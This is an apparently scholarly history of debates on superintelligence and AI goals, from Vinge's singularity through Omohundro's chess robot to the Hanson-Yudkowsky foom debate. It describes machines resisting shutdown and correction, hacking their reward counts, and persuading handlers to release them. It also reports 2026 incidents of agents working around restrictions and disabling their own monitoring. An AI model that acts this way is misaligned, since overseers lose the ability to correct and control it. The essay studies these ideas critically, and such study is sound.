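Hal Finney (1998), a programmer, went further on the mailing list and argued that humans might predict a few things about a superintelligence, since even insects can predict the few things about humans that matter to them. A butterfly doesn't know what a human is, but it treats one as a large animal to avoid, which is often right. Lice and cockroaches have thrived by living with people.

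Nielsen argued from physics that some predictions about superintelligence were possible. Prediction only requires that some outcomes be more likely than others, and natural laws rule out many outcomes. For example, a superintelligence presumably couldn't send signals faster than light. In 1982 physicists found that nobody can build a device to copy an unknown quantum state, a result that followed from theory they had known since the 1920s. Nielsen thought people might be able to discover many more such limits before a superintelligence existed.

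Bostrom complained that Vinge had combined three claims: that progress would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would arrive, and that nobody could predict what came next. He pointed out that the third is stronger than the claim that we know little about the future. If we can't know what will happen, there is no point in trying to make the outcome a good one, because nobody can tell which present actions would help. He thought some things were predictable, for instance from the values that the machines' makers gave them. He and Hanson both called the idea of unpredictability a "mental block". Hanson wrote that it stopped a great many clever people from thinking past a certain point, and that Vinge ought to rebuke those of his fans who criticized anyone for trying.

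This was the most consequential dispute of the 1998 discussion, since anybody who hoped to influence what a superintelligence would do first had to reject the strong form of Vinge's claim. Vinge had already half rejected it in his 1993 paper, which describes the inhabitants of the world after the singularity in some detail, including how they copy and merge parts of their minds. In 1998 he said that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only intuitions, and that over the past five or ten years he had come to find a more "level-headed" view increasingly plausible. He could imagine a mind whose top level was not much deeper than a human's but which drew on a vastly more complicated organisation underneath. He also agreed that if the change came slowly, thinking about it in advance would be "a matter of life and death". He said his intuition still favoured the strong version, but he put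 more weight on a milder claim that hardly anyone had disputed, that progress would become less knowable than in the past.

### A surge or a singularity

More had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he doubted that a singularity would follow. He observed that billions of human-level intelligences already exist, some of them cognitive scientists, and they haven't made anything smarter than themselves. A machine that thought like a person but much faster would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and it would need money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations to get anything done. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity gains began to appear. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with great improvements taking years, decades or even centuries. Alexander Chislenko, another of the thirteen, similarly argued that if we can model an insect's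 mind today, a computer a million times faster will give us "a lot of very fast insects".

More's comparison with scientists is weaker than it looks, because scientists can't rewrite their own brains or make a thousand copies of their best colleague. But his point about experiments and institutions would apply to any kind of mind.

Hanson objected that people make the easy improvements first. Average scores on intelligence tests had risen for most of a century, and engineers had acquired better computers to design with, but neither change had made chips improve at an accelerating rate. "While engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder," he wrote. He also argued that cheaper thinking would make the economy larger once, but would not necessarily make it grow faster from then on.

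On the mailing list, Hanson added that computers had become enormously faster during the twentieth century without much effect on growth. Finney replied that computers still did too little of the world's thinking to have a visible effect. Once their total power was a thousand and then a million times humanity's, he argued, problem-solving might increase in proportion. Hanson accepted this for the sake of argument and estimated that it implied a doubling perhaps every two years, which he wasn't sure was fast enough for Vinge. If he meant a doubling of the economy, that is growth of about 41 percent a year, compared with the roughly 3 percent the world was used to. The two sides had such different ideas of "fast" that Hanson could consider unprecedented growth and still treat it as an objection.

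Vinge said he hoped for a slow transition, which would be much safer, but expected a very fast one. When he ranked the possibilities that September, he put a sudden takeoff first. He put second a future with no singularity, in which programmers never learned to manage complexity. He had made up a law for that future, which he didn't claim was true, that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. Every tenfold improvement in hardware would then add the same amount to software's effectiveness, and a millionfold improvement would add only six times that amount.

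Vinge suggested a way to tell where progress was heading. If programmers kept engineering software by deterministic methods, he would bet on logarithmic progress. If they turned to something more like biology, then in ten or fifteen years people might describe the most powerful systems as they describe animals, and the singularity would be likely. From about 2012, much of AI came to rely on neural networks, which learn from data and whose makers often have to discover their behaviour by experiment. Vinge's indicator was a good one, and it is a better reason to take him seriously than the hardware curves were.

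Near the end of the two weeks, Hanson posted "O.K. Uncle" and admitted that his attempt at a focused discussion had been a mistake. He now thought Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge was unwilling to elaborate on or defend his dramatic opinions about timing. This was a little harsh, since Vinge had given a reason, the speed of simulation, though it was an analogy from which an economist couldn't derive a growth rate.

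### Bill Joy changes the subject

In March 2000, warnings about advanced technology reached a much larger public when *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a 20,000-word essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy's position made him hard for the computer industry to dismiss, and the journalist John Markoff (2000) called him "an unlikely prophet" who was breaking ranks with a habitually optimistic industry. According to Dixon's (2000) summary for a New Jersey newspaper, Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant holding back from the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

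Max More answered in May 2000 with Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. He argued that relinquishment was impossible, because six billion people would never agree to it and those who did would disarm themselves. He pointed to nuclear weapons, which had spread even though they are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect. He also thought relinquishment was wrong, because the same technologies could relieve disease, disability and ageing.

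The nuclear example only partly supports More's argument. Controls had not stopped nuclear weapons from spreading, but they had slowed the spread a great deal, since only about eight countries had the weapons 55 years after Hiroshima. More had a better reason for pessimism about control, which was that the technologies themselves, unlike bombs, could bring ordinary people large benefits.

More was also offended that Joy showed little sign of having read the people who had been discussing these dangers for twelve years. A scientist who publishes a paper, he wrote, is supposed to have read the earlier work. This was an odd complaint, because the movement published mostly in its own magazine and on its own mailing list, where a newcomer had little chance of finding its work. More did concede that runaway superintelligence had received less attention than nanotechnology, perhaps because AI seemed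 to recede with every step towards it, and that it needed more thought.

### "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?"

Joy met some of his opponents on 1 April 2000, when Hofstadter held a symposium at Stanford called *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* It was free and open to the public, and the speakers included a computer executive and a magazine editor as well as professors. The main speakers were Kurzweil, Moravec, Joy and John Holland, who invented genetic algorithms. The panel also included John Koza, who had developed Holland's idea into a way of evolving computer programs, the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, the astronomer Frank Drake and Kevin Kelly of *Wired*. One audience member estimated the crowd at 700 to 800 in an account of the same title, published by The Integrity Papers (2000).

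Hofstadter began by admitting that he had stacked the panel, but people who were there disagreed about whom he had left out. One told the Extropians list that it was the anti-technology movement. Mike Linksvayer (2000), in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, corrected him, saying that the missing people were those who believe intelligence requires a biological brain. The Integrity Papers support Linksvayer, since they report Hofstadter's explanation that he didn't want another debate on whether machines could be conscious. Skipping that argument, which had occupied Searle and Penrose, let the panel spend the afternoon on what machines might do and when, but it also meant that the audience never heard the case that the whole subject was a mistake.

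Kurzweil and Moravec expected machines to match people within decades. Moravec described a series of household robots that would at first be comparable to a lizard, then to a mouse, and after thirty or forty years would be able to reason. He thought the first, a general-purpose machine with arms that could run programs for many different chores, might arrive as soon as 2010. No such machine had arrived by then, and in 2014 Brooks's example of a household robot was still a vacuum cleaner.

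Holland and Koza, who both worked on programs that improve by a kind of evolution, expected slower progress. Holland compared AI with fusion power, which had taken billions of dollars over five decades and made little progress because it lacked good theory. When Kurzweil said that software was improving exponentially too, Holland asked how, and by Linksvayer's account Kurzweil could cite only better tools for programmers. Koza had repeatedly found that evolving a program to imitate some tiny piece of human perception, perhaps a second's worth of brain activity, took about 10¹⁵ operations, or nearly four months at a hundred million operations a second. Kurzweil replied, reasonably, that evolution has to find the program only once, and after that anyone can copy it. But someone still has to find all the other programs that make up a mind, and Holland doubted that anybody knew how to look for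 them.

The panel split differently over Joy's proposal. Koza gave Joy some support, while Merkle and Moravec opposed him with help from Kurzweil. Joy talked mostly about engineered diseases, which a few murderous people might one day make in a basement. Moravec replied that societies develop something like an immune system, and that a thousand times as many people would work on the cure as had worked on the disease. He put the chance of stopping the technologies at essentially zero. Kurzweil read out a spoof press release in which Joy gave up developing software, and the audience laughed. Before the end, Kurzweil granted that some caution was probably wise.

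In a talk available as The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, Kelly thought that replacement was unlikely because new species usually find new niches instead of pushing old ones out. Humans are an exception that weakens his argument, since they have pushed out many species. He adopted Moravec's picture of robots as humanity's children and concluded that people should instil values in them before letting them go, but he didn't say how.

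### Speed without referees

The informality of these exchanges had advantages. Replies could come quickly. On 7 September 1998, Hanson answered one of Finney's posts three hours after Finney sent it, whereas Chalmers's paper on computation did not get its symposium for almost twenty years. Participants also didn't need credentials. Yudkowsky was nineteen and had no degree, but Hanson examined his argument about ever-faster doublings of computer speed and called it "the closest I've seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth". Participants could also speculate at length about a world centuries away, which no journal of the time was likely to print.

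The format also had no referees or editors to insist on evidence, as Hanson's criticism of the doubling argument shows. If designers' thinking time sets the pace, he said, then more people designing chips should have meant faster doubling, and it didn't seem to have. "Anyone have figures on this?" he asked. Somebody could have looked them up, but none of the fifteen posts that he later put online includes any. Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had meant the argument only as an illustration and that, taken literally, it did not describe a plausible situation. He now gave a reason for expecting a singularity that nobody could test: "Because I, personally, think I can do it", given a Manhattan Project and enough computing power.

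He judged the discussion as a whole more shrewdly. In a parody of the King James Bible, he had the singularity reveal itself to a mathematician, a nanotechnologist, an economist and a "cognitive engineer" (himself), each of whom thought it belonged to his own profession. They knew a little about one another's subjects, he wrote, but "each of them placed confidence in their own field above all others". Nielsen, who had argued in 1998 for thinking about the future in probabilities, later tried to assign probabilities to the singularity itself. In his essay *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, he breaks the forecast into steps and accepts any probability between 0.1 and 0.9 for the step about machine intelligence.

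Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* advertised the recording of the Stanford symposium as "the best debate on machine intelligence seen in academia in years". Foresight was a nanotechnology group with which Merkle was associated. The symposium may well have been the best in years, but it lasted one afternoon. Moravec, Holland and Koza had technical experience that the 1998 discussion lacked, but neither event gave a laboratory anything to build or test. Holland got a one-sentence reply when he asked for evidence about software, the sort of question an AI researcher could have worked on for a year.

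## How did the question become what a superintelligent machine would want?

In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's singularity, neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky worried much that a superintelligent machine would have the wrong values, but their reasons were incompatible. Bostrom expected the machine to have whatever values its makers gave it. He thought a superintelligence could plausibly have the sole purpose of turning the matter of the universe into park benches, although he couldn't think why anyone would want to make one. He believed a machine would acquire unintended values only if its makers made a serious mistake. He also rejected the idea that a sufficiently intelligent being would "revolt" and take up a worthier goal. He thought that tendency was at most a law of human psychology.

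From this Bostrom derived a forecast, the "track hypothesis". The world would probably settle into one of a set of end states, each containing as much as possible of some value that powerful people might plausibly hold when the first superintelligence appeared. Anyone who wanted to predict the far future therefore had to find out what the builders would want. Bostrom did not include an end state for values that nobody wanted.

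Yudkowsky trusted the machines because they would be intelligent. He argued that they would be better than humans at working out the ultimate good and more likely to act on it. If they exterminated humanity, he believed, they would do so for reasons that sufficiently intelligent humans would accept. He admitted that he could be "suicidally wrong" if morality was a product of evolution and not a truth to discover. He also thought it dangerous to give a machine a fixed goal such as serving humans, because its understanding of "serve" or "humans" might change.

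Yudkowsky had called the singularity both good and nearly inevitable. Vinge said he had great sympathy with this view, but that his sympathy made him suspicious. He pointed out that many successful ideologies had combined those two claims, whether or not they were true.

### From a rare mistake to a likely one

Within three years Yudkowsky had stopped relying on machines to discover the good for themselves. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which the Singularity Institute published that June, defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and don't harm them, in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition also covers far more advanced machines, so he ruled out any method that depended on the AI being stupid or misinformed.

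He borrowed his standard of caution from engineering. He wrote that someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue should assume half the expected traffic, while the engineer should assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Likewise, a cautious forecaster would expect AI to improve slowly and humans to remain able to unplug it, but a cautious designer should prepare for an AI that reaches superintelligence in weeks or hours, makers who have made "fundamental philosophical errors", and no chance to repair a fatal error.

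Yudkowsky now wrote that "programmer error is nearly certain", but he didn't think disaster was. He distinguished the *content* of friendliness, meaning the right decision in a given case, from its *acquisition*, the ability to learn what is right, and its *structure*, which makes the AI want to learn it. If the programmers got acquisition and structure right, the AI would help them correct their mistakes about content. He considered a sceptic's story in which people ask an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and it turns the solar system into computers, killing everyone. He replied that the story is alarming only because everyone can see that this is unfriendly. An AI that fully understood how humans make such judgements might be safe without any compromises in its design. But an AI could understand that people object and still not care, so safety depended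 on the structure, which he had described at length in words but not turned into a working program.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dated his real change of mind to late 2002, when he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realised what they would have done. He wrote that in 2001 he had acknowledged the problem of Friendly AI without emotionally believing that he could fail, like a teenager who doesn't bother with a seat belt. He had even built careful arguments for pressing ahead at full speed. He also gave a social reason for the delay, which was that people who wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI competent across about the range of tasks humans can do, respected those who were writing code, and he lost status by saying "I'm not ready to write code". He wrote this account six years later as a story of enlightenment, but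 it fits the 2001 text, which lists many possible errors and treats nearly all of them as repairable.

Bostrom's change of mind is less well documented. In 1998 he couldn't imagine anyone choosing to build a machine that wanted park benches. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) described a superintelligence that turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories because "a well-meaning team of programmers make a big mistake" in designing its goals. He didn't say how likely the mistake was or why he now took it more seriously, though he cited *Creating Friendly AI* on making friendliness the top goal. His other assumptions made a single mistake very dangerous. He thought superintelligence might follow human-level AI within days and have no rival, and that even a superintelligence confined to an isolated computer might persuade its handlers to let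 it out.

He also argued that a machine's goals would be stable. If its top goal is X, and changing itself to want Y would make X less likely, it won't make the change. The Singularity Institute later illustrated this with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill he knew would make him want to kill people, and offered the comparison as grounds for hope (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2010). Bostrom also found the argument reassuring, because a friendly machine would stay friendly. But he noted elsewhere in his paper that, by the same reasoning, a paperclip machine would resist correction.

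Despite all this, Bostrom recommended building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because advanced nanotechnology might also destroy humanity and a superintelligence that arrived first could prevent that. For example, if nanotechnology carries a 10 percent risk and superintelligence a 20 percent risk, the total risk is 20 percent if superintelligence comes first and removes the other danger. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the total is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28 percent. This argument assumes that hurrying doesn't make superintelligence more dangerous. If haste raised that risk from 20 to 30 percent, the conclusion would reverse. The more likely a design mistake seems, the more valuable extra time is.

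### Hibbard and the smiling faces

By 2006 Yudkowsky thought that most proposals for safe AI would fail, including his own earlier ones. That year he circulated a draft chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited and which appeared in 2008 (Yudkowsky 2006). He opened the chapter by claiming that the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it". His example was Bill Hibbard, whose paper the machine ethics symposium had rejected in 2005.

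In 2001 Hibbard proposed giving intelligent machines "unconditional love for all humans". Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire this learned recognition into more powerful machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behaviour brings it the most reward. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine, if it became superintelligent, would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces.

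Hibbard objected to the draft, and he and Yudkowsky argued on several mailing lists in June 2006. Yudkowsky said the book's editors wanted him to name people who held the views he criticised. Most of them had argued only in conversation or by e-mail, and he thought it unfair to judge a message written in half an hour as if it were a paper. So he picked Hibbard, who had published in what Yudkowsky called a peer-reviewed AI journal. In fact it was a computer graphics periodical, and Hibbard described the piece as a column.

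In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the scenario contradictory because it requires a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. In an e-mail, Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether he was predicting a failure of intelligence or of friendliness.

Yudkowsky chose friendliness, and answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as someone else would. Any program can tell a smiley from a human smile, because their pixels differ. But nothing in either image shows which one the program's makers want to count as happiness. He imagined training an AI on three human smiles marked "plus" and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars marked "minus". Later it meets eighteen new things, including two human smiles and three molecular smileys. The rules "human smiles only" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit the training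 examples perfectly, but the first picks out two of the new things and the second picks out five.

There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to sort eighteen things into plus and minus, and the fifteen examples by themselves don't exclude any of them. Which one the learner picks depends on its built-in preferences among rules, and extra computing power doesn't make those preferences match anyone's wishes. Yudkowsky's AI also wouldn't meet the problem early enough for anyone to correct it. While it is weak, it can't make smileys in bulk, so nobody teaches it that they don't count. Once it can, its makers' frowns count for little against an enormous number of tiny smiles.

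Hibbard had already changed his proposal in a 2004 paper, so that the machine would keep learning what happiness was and be rewarded when living people agreed. Yudkowsky saw no important difference, because the machine could count tiny loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as agreement. Hibbard asked him to attack a stronger version, in which the machine recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human does. This machine would also count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it gained nothing by killing the miserable, and average happiness, so that it gained nothing by multiplying people. Yudkowsky dismissed these changes as futile, comparing them to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*.

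Yudkowsky was right about classification, and Hibbard's charge of contradiction fails. But Hibbard was entitled to ask for a general argument, and Yudkowsky gave him a vivid example and a story about an army neural network that supposedly learned to detect cloudy days instead of tanks. Yudkowsky himself warned in a note that the tank story might be apocryphal. He also refused to replace the 2001 quotation with one from the later paper, saying that no paragraph there was as clear to outsiders. Yet he would have been "rightly offended" if anyone had presented *Creating Friendly AI* as his current view. When Hibbard suggested that Yudkowsky must still accept parts of that work, Yudkowsky couldn't think of a single positive proposal in it that he would still call correct. He did agree to add a footnote linking to Hibbard's reply. In a later blog post, *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky used the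 same quotation again and described Hibbard's reply as "indignant".

Six years later Hibbard found a different fault in his own idea. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he wrote that the machine would get the most reward by modifying humans to be easier to satisfy. He credited the general point to two AI researchers, Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey, and said that his paper *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, from the same year, superseded the proposal. His later technical work defined an agent's utility by its model of the world, so that the agent would gain nothing by deceiving itself about what it had achieved. This work belonged with the new formal research on learning values. Hibbard called the smiley argument "moot", but the error he admitted is more serious than the one Yudkowsky had alleged, because it would occur even if the machine recognised happiness perfectly.

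Each man also thought the other had neglected the hard part. Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) objected to the Singularity Institute's dismissal of politics; Yudkowsky had expected any AI regulations that Congress passed to be "completely unworkable". In 2006 Yudkowsky complained that Hibbard seemed to think the theory was fairly easy and the main issue was political. These positions are compatible, because safety would require both knowing how to build safe values and making companies use that knowledge.

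The exchange also raised the question of whose classification the machine should learn. People might sort even the training examples differently if they knew more or thought faster. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky had already revised the aim of Friendly AI along these lines. He and his colleagues later defended the change by arguing that an AI programmed with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. Bostrom had similarly suggested in 2003 that people could ask a superintelligence how they would judge an outcome after thinking about it for a very long time. Both ideas need a machine that already wants to answer the question honestly.

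### Omohundro's chess robot

Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about which goals a machine would learn. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that machines with almost any goal would be dangerous in much the same way. He presented the argument on 3 March 2008 at a workshop after the first conference on AGI, in Memphis, where the audience consisted largely of people trying to build such systems. Another speaker had joked that some of them might prefer to hear about chess machines rather than military robots, so Omohundro took a chess robot as his example. In the transcript, Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the argument runs roughly as follows:

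1. An intelligent system has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. It doesn't matter whether engineers build it from neural networks, logic or anything else.
2. One such action is to improve its own software or hardware, which helps with everything it does afterwards. If its makers try to prevent this, it will treat their barriers as problems to solve, for example by building another machine to do the forbidden computation.
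3. A careless change might alter its goal. The system therefore has reason to study itself and to state its goal explicitly, as a utility function that gives every outcome a score.
4. Inconsistent preferences waste resources, so the system has reason to remove them and become a rational agent in the economist's sense.
5. It protects its utility function, because a future self with different goals wouldn't pursue the present ones.
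6. It protects itself, because a robot that someone has switched off plays no chess. It also acquires space, time, matter and energy, which help with almost any goal, and it has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

The result, he said, would be like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", unless the designers took great care.

Step 4 uses a theorem from economics. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. They will travel in circles for ever, and anyone who can charge them $10 for each move makes $30 a circuit. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent that avoids all such traps behaves as if it gave each outcome a utility U and a probability p, and chose the action with the highest expected utility:

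expected utility = Σ p(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

Competition and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that rivals are currently exploiting. Omohundro thought a machine that could examine its own design would look for all its weaknesses before any rival exploited them.

However, the theorem alone does not support steps 5 and 6, because any behaviour fits some utility function. Even a robot that lets people switch it off fits a function that gives that outcome a high score. The two steps also need the assumption that the machine's utility depends on results in the world, such as games won, and that more of these results are always better.

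Given that assumption, suppose the robot can expect to win 1,000 more games if it stays on. An attempt to disable the switch has a one in fifty chance of success and means giving up ten games it could otherwise win before the shutdown. The attempt gains 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 games on average, more than the ten given up, so a robot whose only goal is to win games would make it. But if its goal is only to win the current game, and its owner waits until that game ends to switch it off, it gains nothing by disabling the switch.

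Omohundro listed exceptions himself. A machine might delete part of its utility function to save storage. It might also give itself a desire for revenge, even if taking revenge would set back its other goals, and tell its rivals in order to deter attacks. He credited this second case to Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute. He also discussed how machines might cheat. If engineers tell a chess robot to maximize its internal count of victories, it can increase the count without playing. He thought engineers could avoid this by defining the goal as what they wanted to happen in the world, although the dispute over smiles had shown how hard that is when the goal is less definite than a win at chess.

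Omohundro had expected listeners to agree that this was a problem and start working on safe designs. Instead, by his account in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), videos of his older lectures show people standing up, red in the face and screaming. He added that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the argument.

### Two theses and their premises

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), published in the academic journal *Minds and Machines*, gave the argument the form that most later writers discuss. According to his orthogonality thesis, a mind with "more or less any level of intelligence" could have almost any final goal. The hedge "more or less" is necessary because a very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a machine whose overriding goal was to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, agents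 with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation.

Orthogonality contradicts what Yudkowsky believed in 1998. His hope depended on the claims that moral truths exist, that a superintelligence would discover them, and that knowing them would move it to act. Philosophers call the last claim moral internalism. By 2016 Yudkowsky was including the rejection of moral internalism in the orthogonality thesis. He did so in a challenge to the economist Bryan Caplan, asking which of Yudkowsky's premises Caplan denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but said the rest contained too much jargon for him to judge.

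The thesis is only about which minds are possible. It gives no reason to think the minds people actually build will have bad goals, so arguing that they will be dangerous requires further premises of quite different kinds.

| Premise | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Great intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals | Philosophical | A sound argument that whoever understands morality must act on it |
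| Survival and resources help with most goals | Mostly logical | Evidence that the goals machines are likely to have are modest or short-term |
| Advanced systems choose actions by their predicted effects on the world | About how systems are built | Highly capable systems that work in some other way |
| A system's picture of the world includes itself and its off switch | About how systems are built | Capable systems that engineers can keep ignorant of both |
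| Makers are likely to get the goals wrong | About how systems are built | A reliable method of specifying or teaching goals |

Philosophers could assess the first two premises without a computer. The others fall within AI practitioners' expertise, but Omohundro had started from a definition of intelligence that assumed the third.

### Do real systems behave like this?

Several critics attacked the third and fourth premises. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves that its programmers defined. More computing power would help the program search that space, but it can't steal a computer because that isn't a move in chess. This is true of chess programs, and would have been true of most AI in 2008, but Omohundro's robot acts in the physical world. The objection shows that his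 argument begins to apply when a system can take actions that affect its own operation. Weld and Etzioni's 1994 softbot could already delete its user's files, but it didn't make plans about itself.

Others doubted that a mind needs a single goal, since humans are the most intelligent agents anyone has studied and their motives are messy. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, treated this as one of four possible weaknesses in the theory. Bostrom had conceded in 2003 that people may have no top goal and that his argument for stable goals need not apply to them. He recommended that engineers give a superintelligence an explicit top goal, which makes stability a design choice rather than a feature of every mind.

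Omohundro replied that an inconsistent system able to redesign itself would remove its inconsistencies, because they waste resources. He may be right, but a system with conflicting motives might also be conflicted about which to keep. A more modest and stronger reply is that a system doesn't have to be an ideal maximiser to protect itself. It only has to pursue some goal competently enough to notice that being switched off would prevent it from succeeding.

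The AI researcher Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, raised a practical difficulty in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 post about his own folly. Legg warned that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AGI design would "probably miss some important things", and he expected the first powerful AGI to arrive before the solution. He was right about at least the first point. Yudkowsky and Omohundro often pictured a machine with a definite utility function inside it, but the leading systems of the 2020s are neural networks in which nobody has written one down.

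Such systems now act on computers and websites, and some of their behaviour resembles step 2 of Omohundro's argument. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) found that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases working around a restriction instead of stopping. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) described two cases in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the system that monitored them. These incidents suggest that a system need not be an ideal maximiser to treat a barrier as a problem to solve.

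The incidents are much weaker evidence of a drive to survive. An agent may get round a restriction because its training rewarded it for finishing tasks, even if it has no lasting goal or interest in staying switched on. OpenAI thought its cases might reflect harmless over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation. The incidents also cannot settle the orthogonality thesis, which covers minds far more capable than these agents.

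## Why could they not agree on how fast machines would improve themselves?

The harm a badly chosen goal can do depends partly on how long people have to notice it. If a machine takes decades to overtake its makers, they can watch and correct it, and their rivals will probably own machines nearly as good, but if it takes a week, they may get only one attempt. Yudkowsky had recommended designing for the fast case since 2001, and Hanson had doubted explosive growth since 1998. In November and December 2008 they argued about it on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI becoming far more intelligent than anything else within weeks or hours.

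Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that it would matter more than almost anything before it, and that somebody should be working on making it friendly. Hanson thought they disagreed most about how likely it was that a single hand-written AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. He put the chance below 1 percent and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

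### Hanson's toolmakers

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It owns a set of tools that help improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build even better ones. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had foreseen much of modern computing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community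 of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

He also argued from a longer span of history, in which growth had been steady for long periods and then jumped to a faster rate with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Judging by the earlier jumps, he thought another was perhaps overdue, and that it would take a few years at most and leave the world economy doubling every week to every month. He put the chance that the pattern would fail at between a quarter and a half.

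Hanson was predicting rapid change by ordinary standards, since an economy that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year. But he doubted that one project would keep the gains. The first form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated every competitor, but farming and industry spread much more evenly. He thought this was mainly because information had become harder to keep secret. He expected leaks, suppliers and shared standards to spread AI in the same way.

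### Yudkowsky's self-rewriting machine

Yudkowsky focused more on how history's inventions came about than on how much people produced. He used the term "optimization process" for anything that hits small targets in a huge space of possibilities. Natural selection does this when it produces a cat, and an engineer does it when designing a car. He argued that for almost all of history, these processes had changed very little while their products changed a great deal. The brains that natural selection built did not redesign it. People invented science, but they still think with much the same brains as the first farmers.

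A machine that could do AI research could use the results to improve itself. Suppose someone asks it to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming task, but the machine uses such an algorithm itself, so it can install the new version and start the next task with a better memory.

Yudkowsky didn't think self-improvement always leads to an explosion. A compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer, can speed itself up once but then has nothing left to improve. Eurisko, a program that Lenat wrote, revised some of its own rules of thumb and then stopped making progress. Yudkowsky compared the difference to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron might lead to 0.9994 more neutrons or to 1.0006. After 10,000 rounds, a thousand neutrons would become two or three in the first case and about 400,000 in the second.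 He expected a self-improving AI either to "flatline" or to "FOOM". It would improve at a pace people could follow only if its returns diminished at exactly the right rate.

Hanson compared modelling machine self-improvement to writing a business plan. A company might study many models of demand and find that it makes billions in about half of them. Investors would still ask how often million-dollar companies make billions, which is hardly ever. He said that being able to construct models of explosive growth tells us little about whether such growth will happen.

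### Which past cases were comparable?

Hanson and Yudkowsky could not agree on what history implied about a self-improving machine. Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against the historical record. As he read it, the theory implied that growth had accelerated most when natural selection and human culture arose, and much less with later improvements such as writing and science. But farming had accelerated growth about as much as the arrival of humans had, and writing could hardly explain this, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers.

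Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't thought of farming as a major innovation, though it did matter because it fed more people who could invent things. He wanted to explain the speed of the search, which population and output measure badly, and it had never occurred to him that his view should produce numerical predictions. Hanson asked why anyone should worry that changes in the search would cause the next acceleration if they had not caused past ones. This was one of his best points, and Yudkowsky never gave him a measure of "optimization" that they could both check against the historical record.

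Yudkowsky's favourite comparison was between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain is about four times as large and comes from mostly the same genes, yet four chimpanzees together can't do what one person can. He inferred that natural selection had not met diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. Hanson answered that a fourfold difference in size was far from enough to show this. The comparison shows that a modest change in a brain can have enormous effects, but it's a single case, and much of what people can do depends on knowledge others collected over thousands of years.

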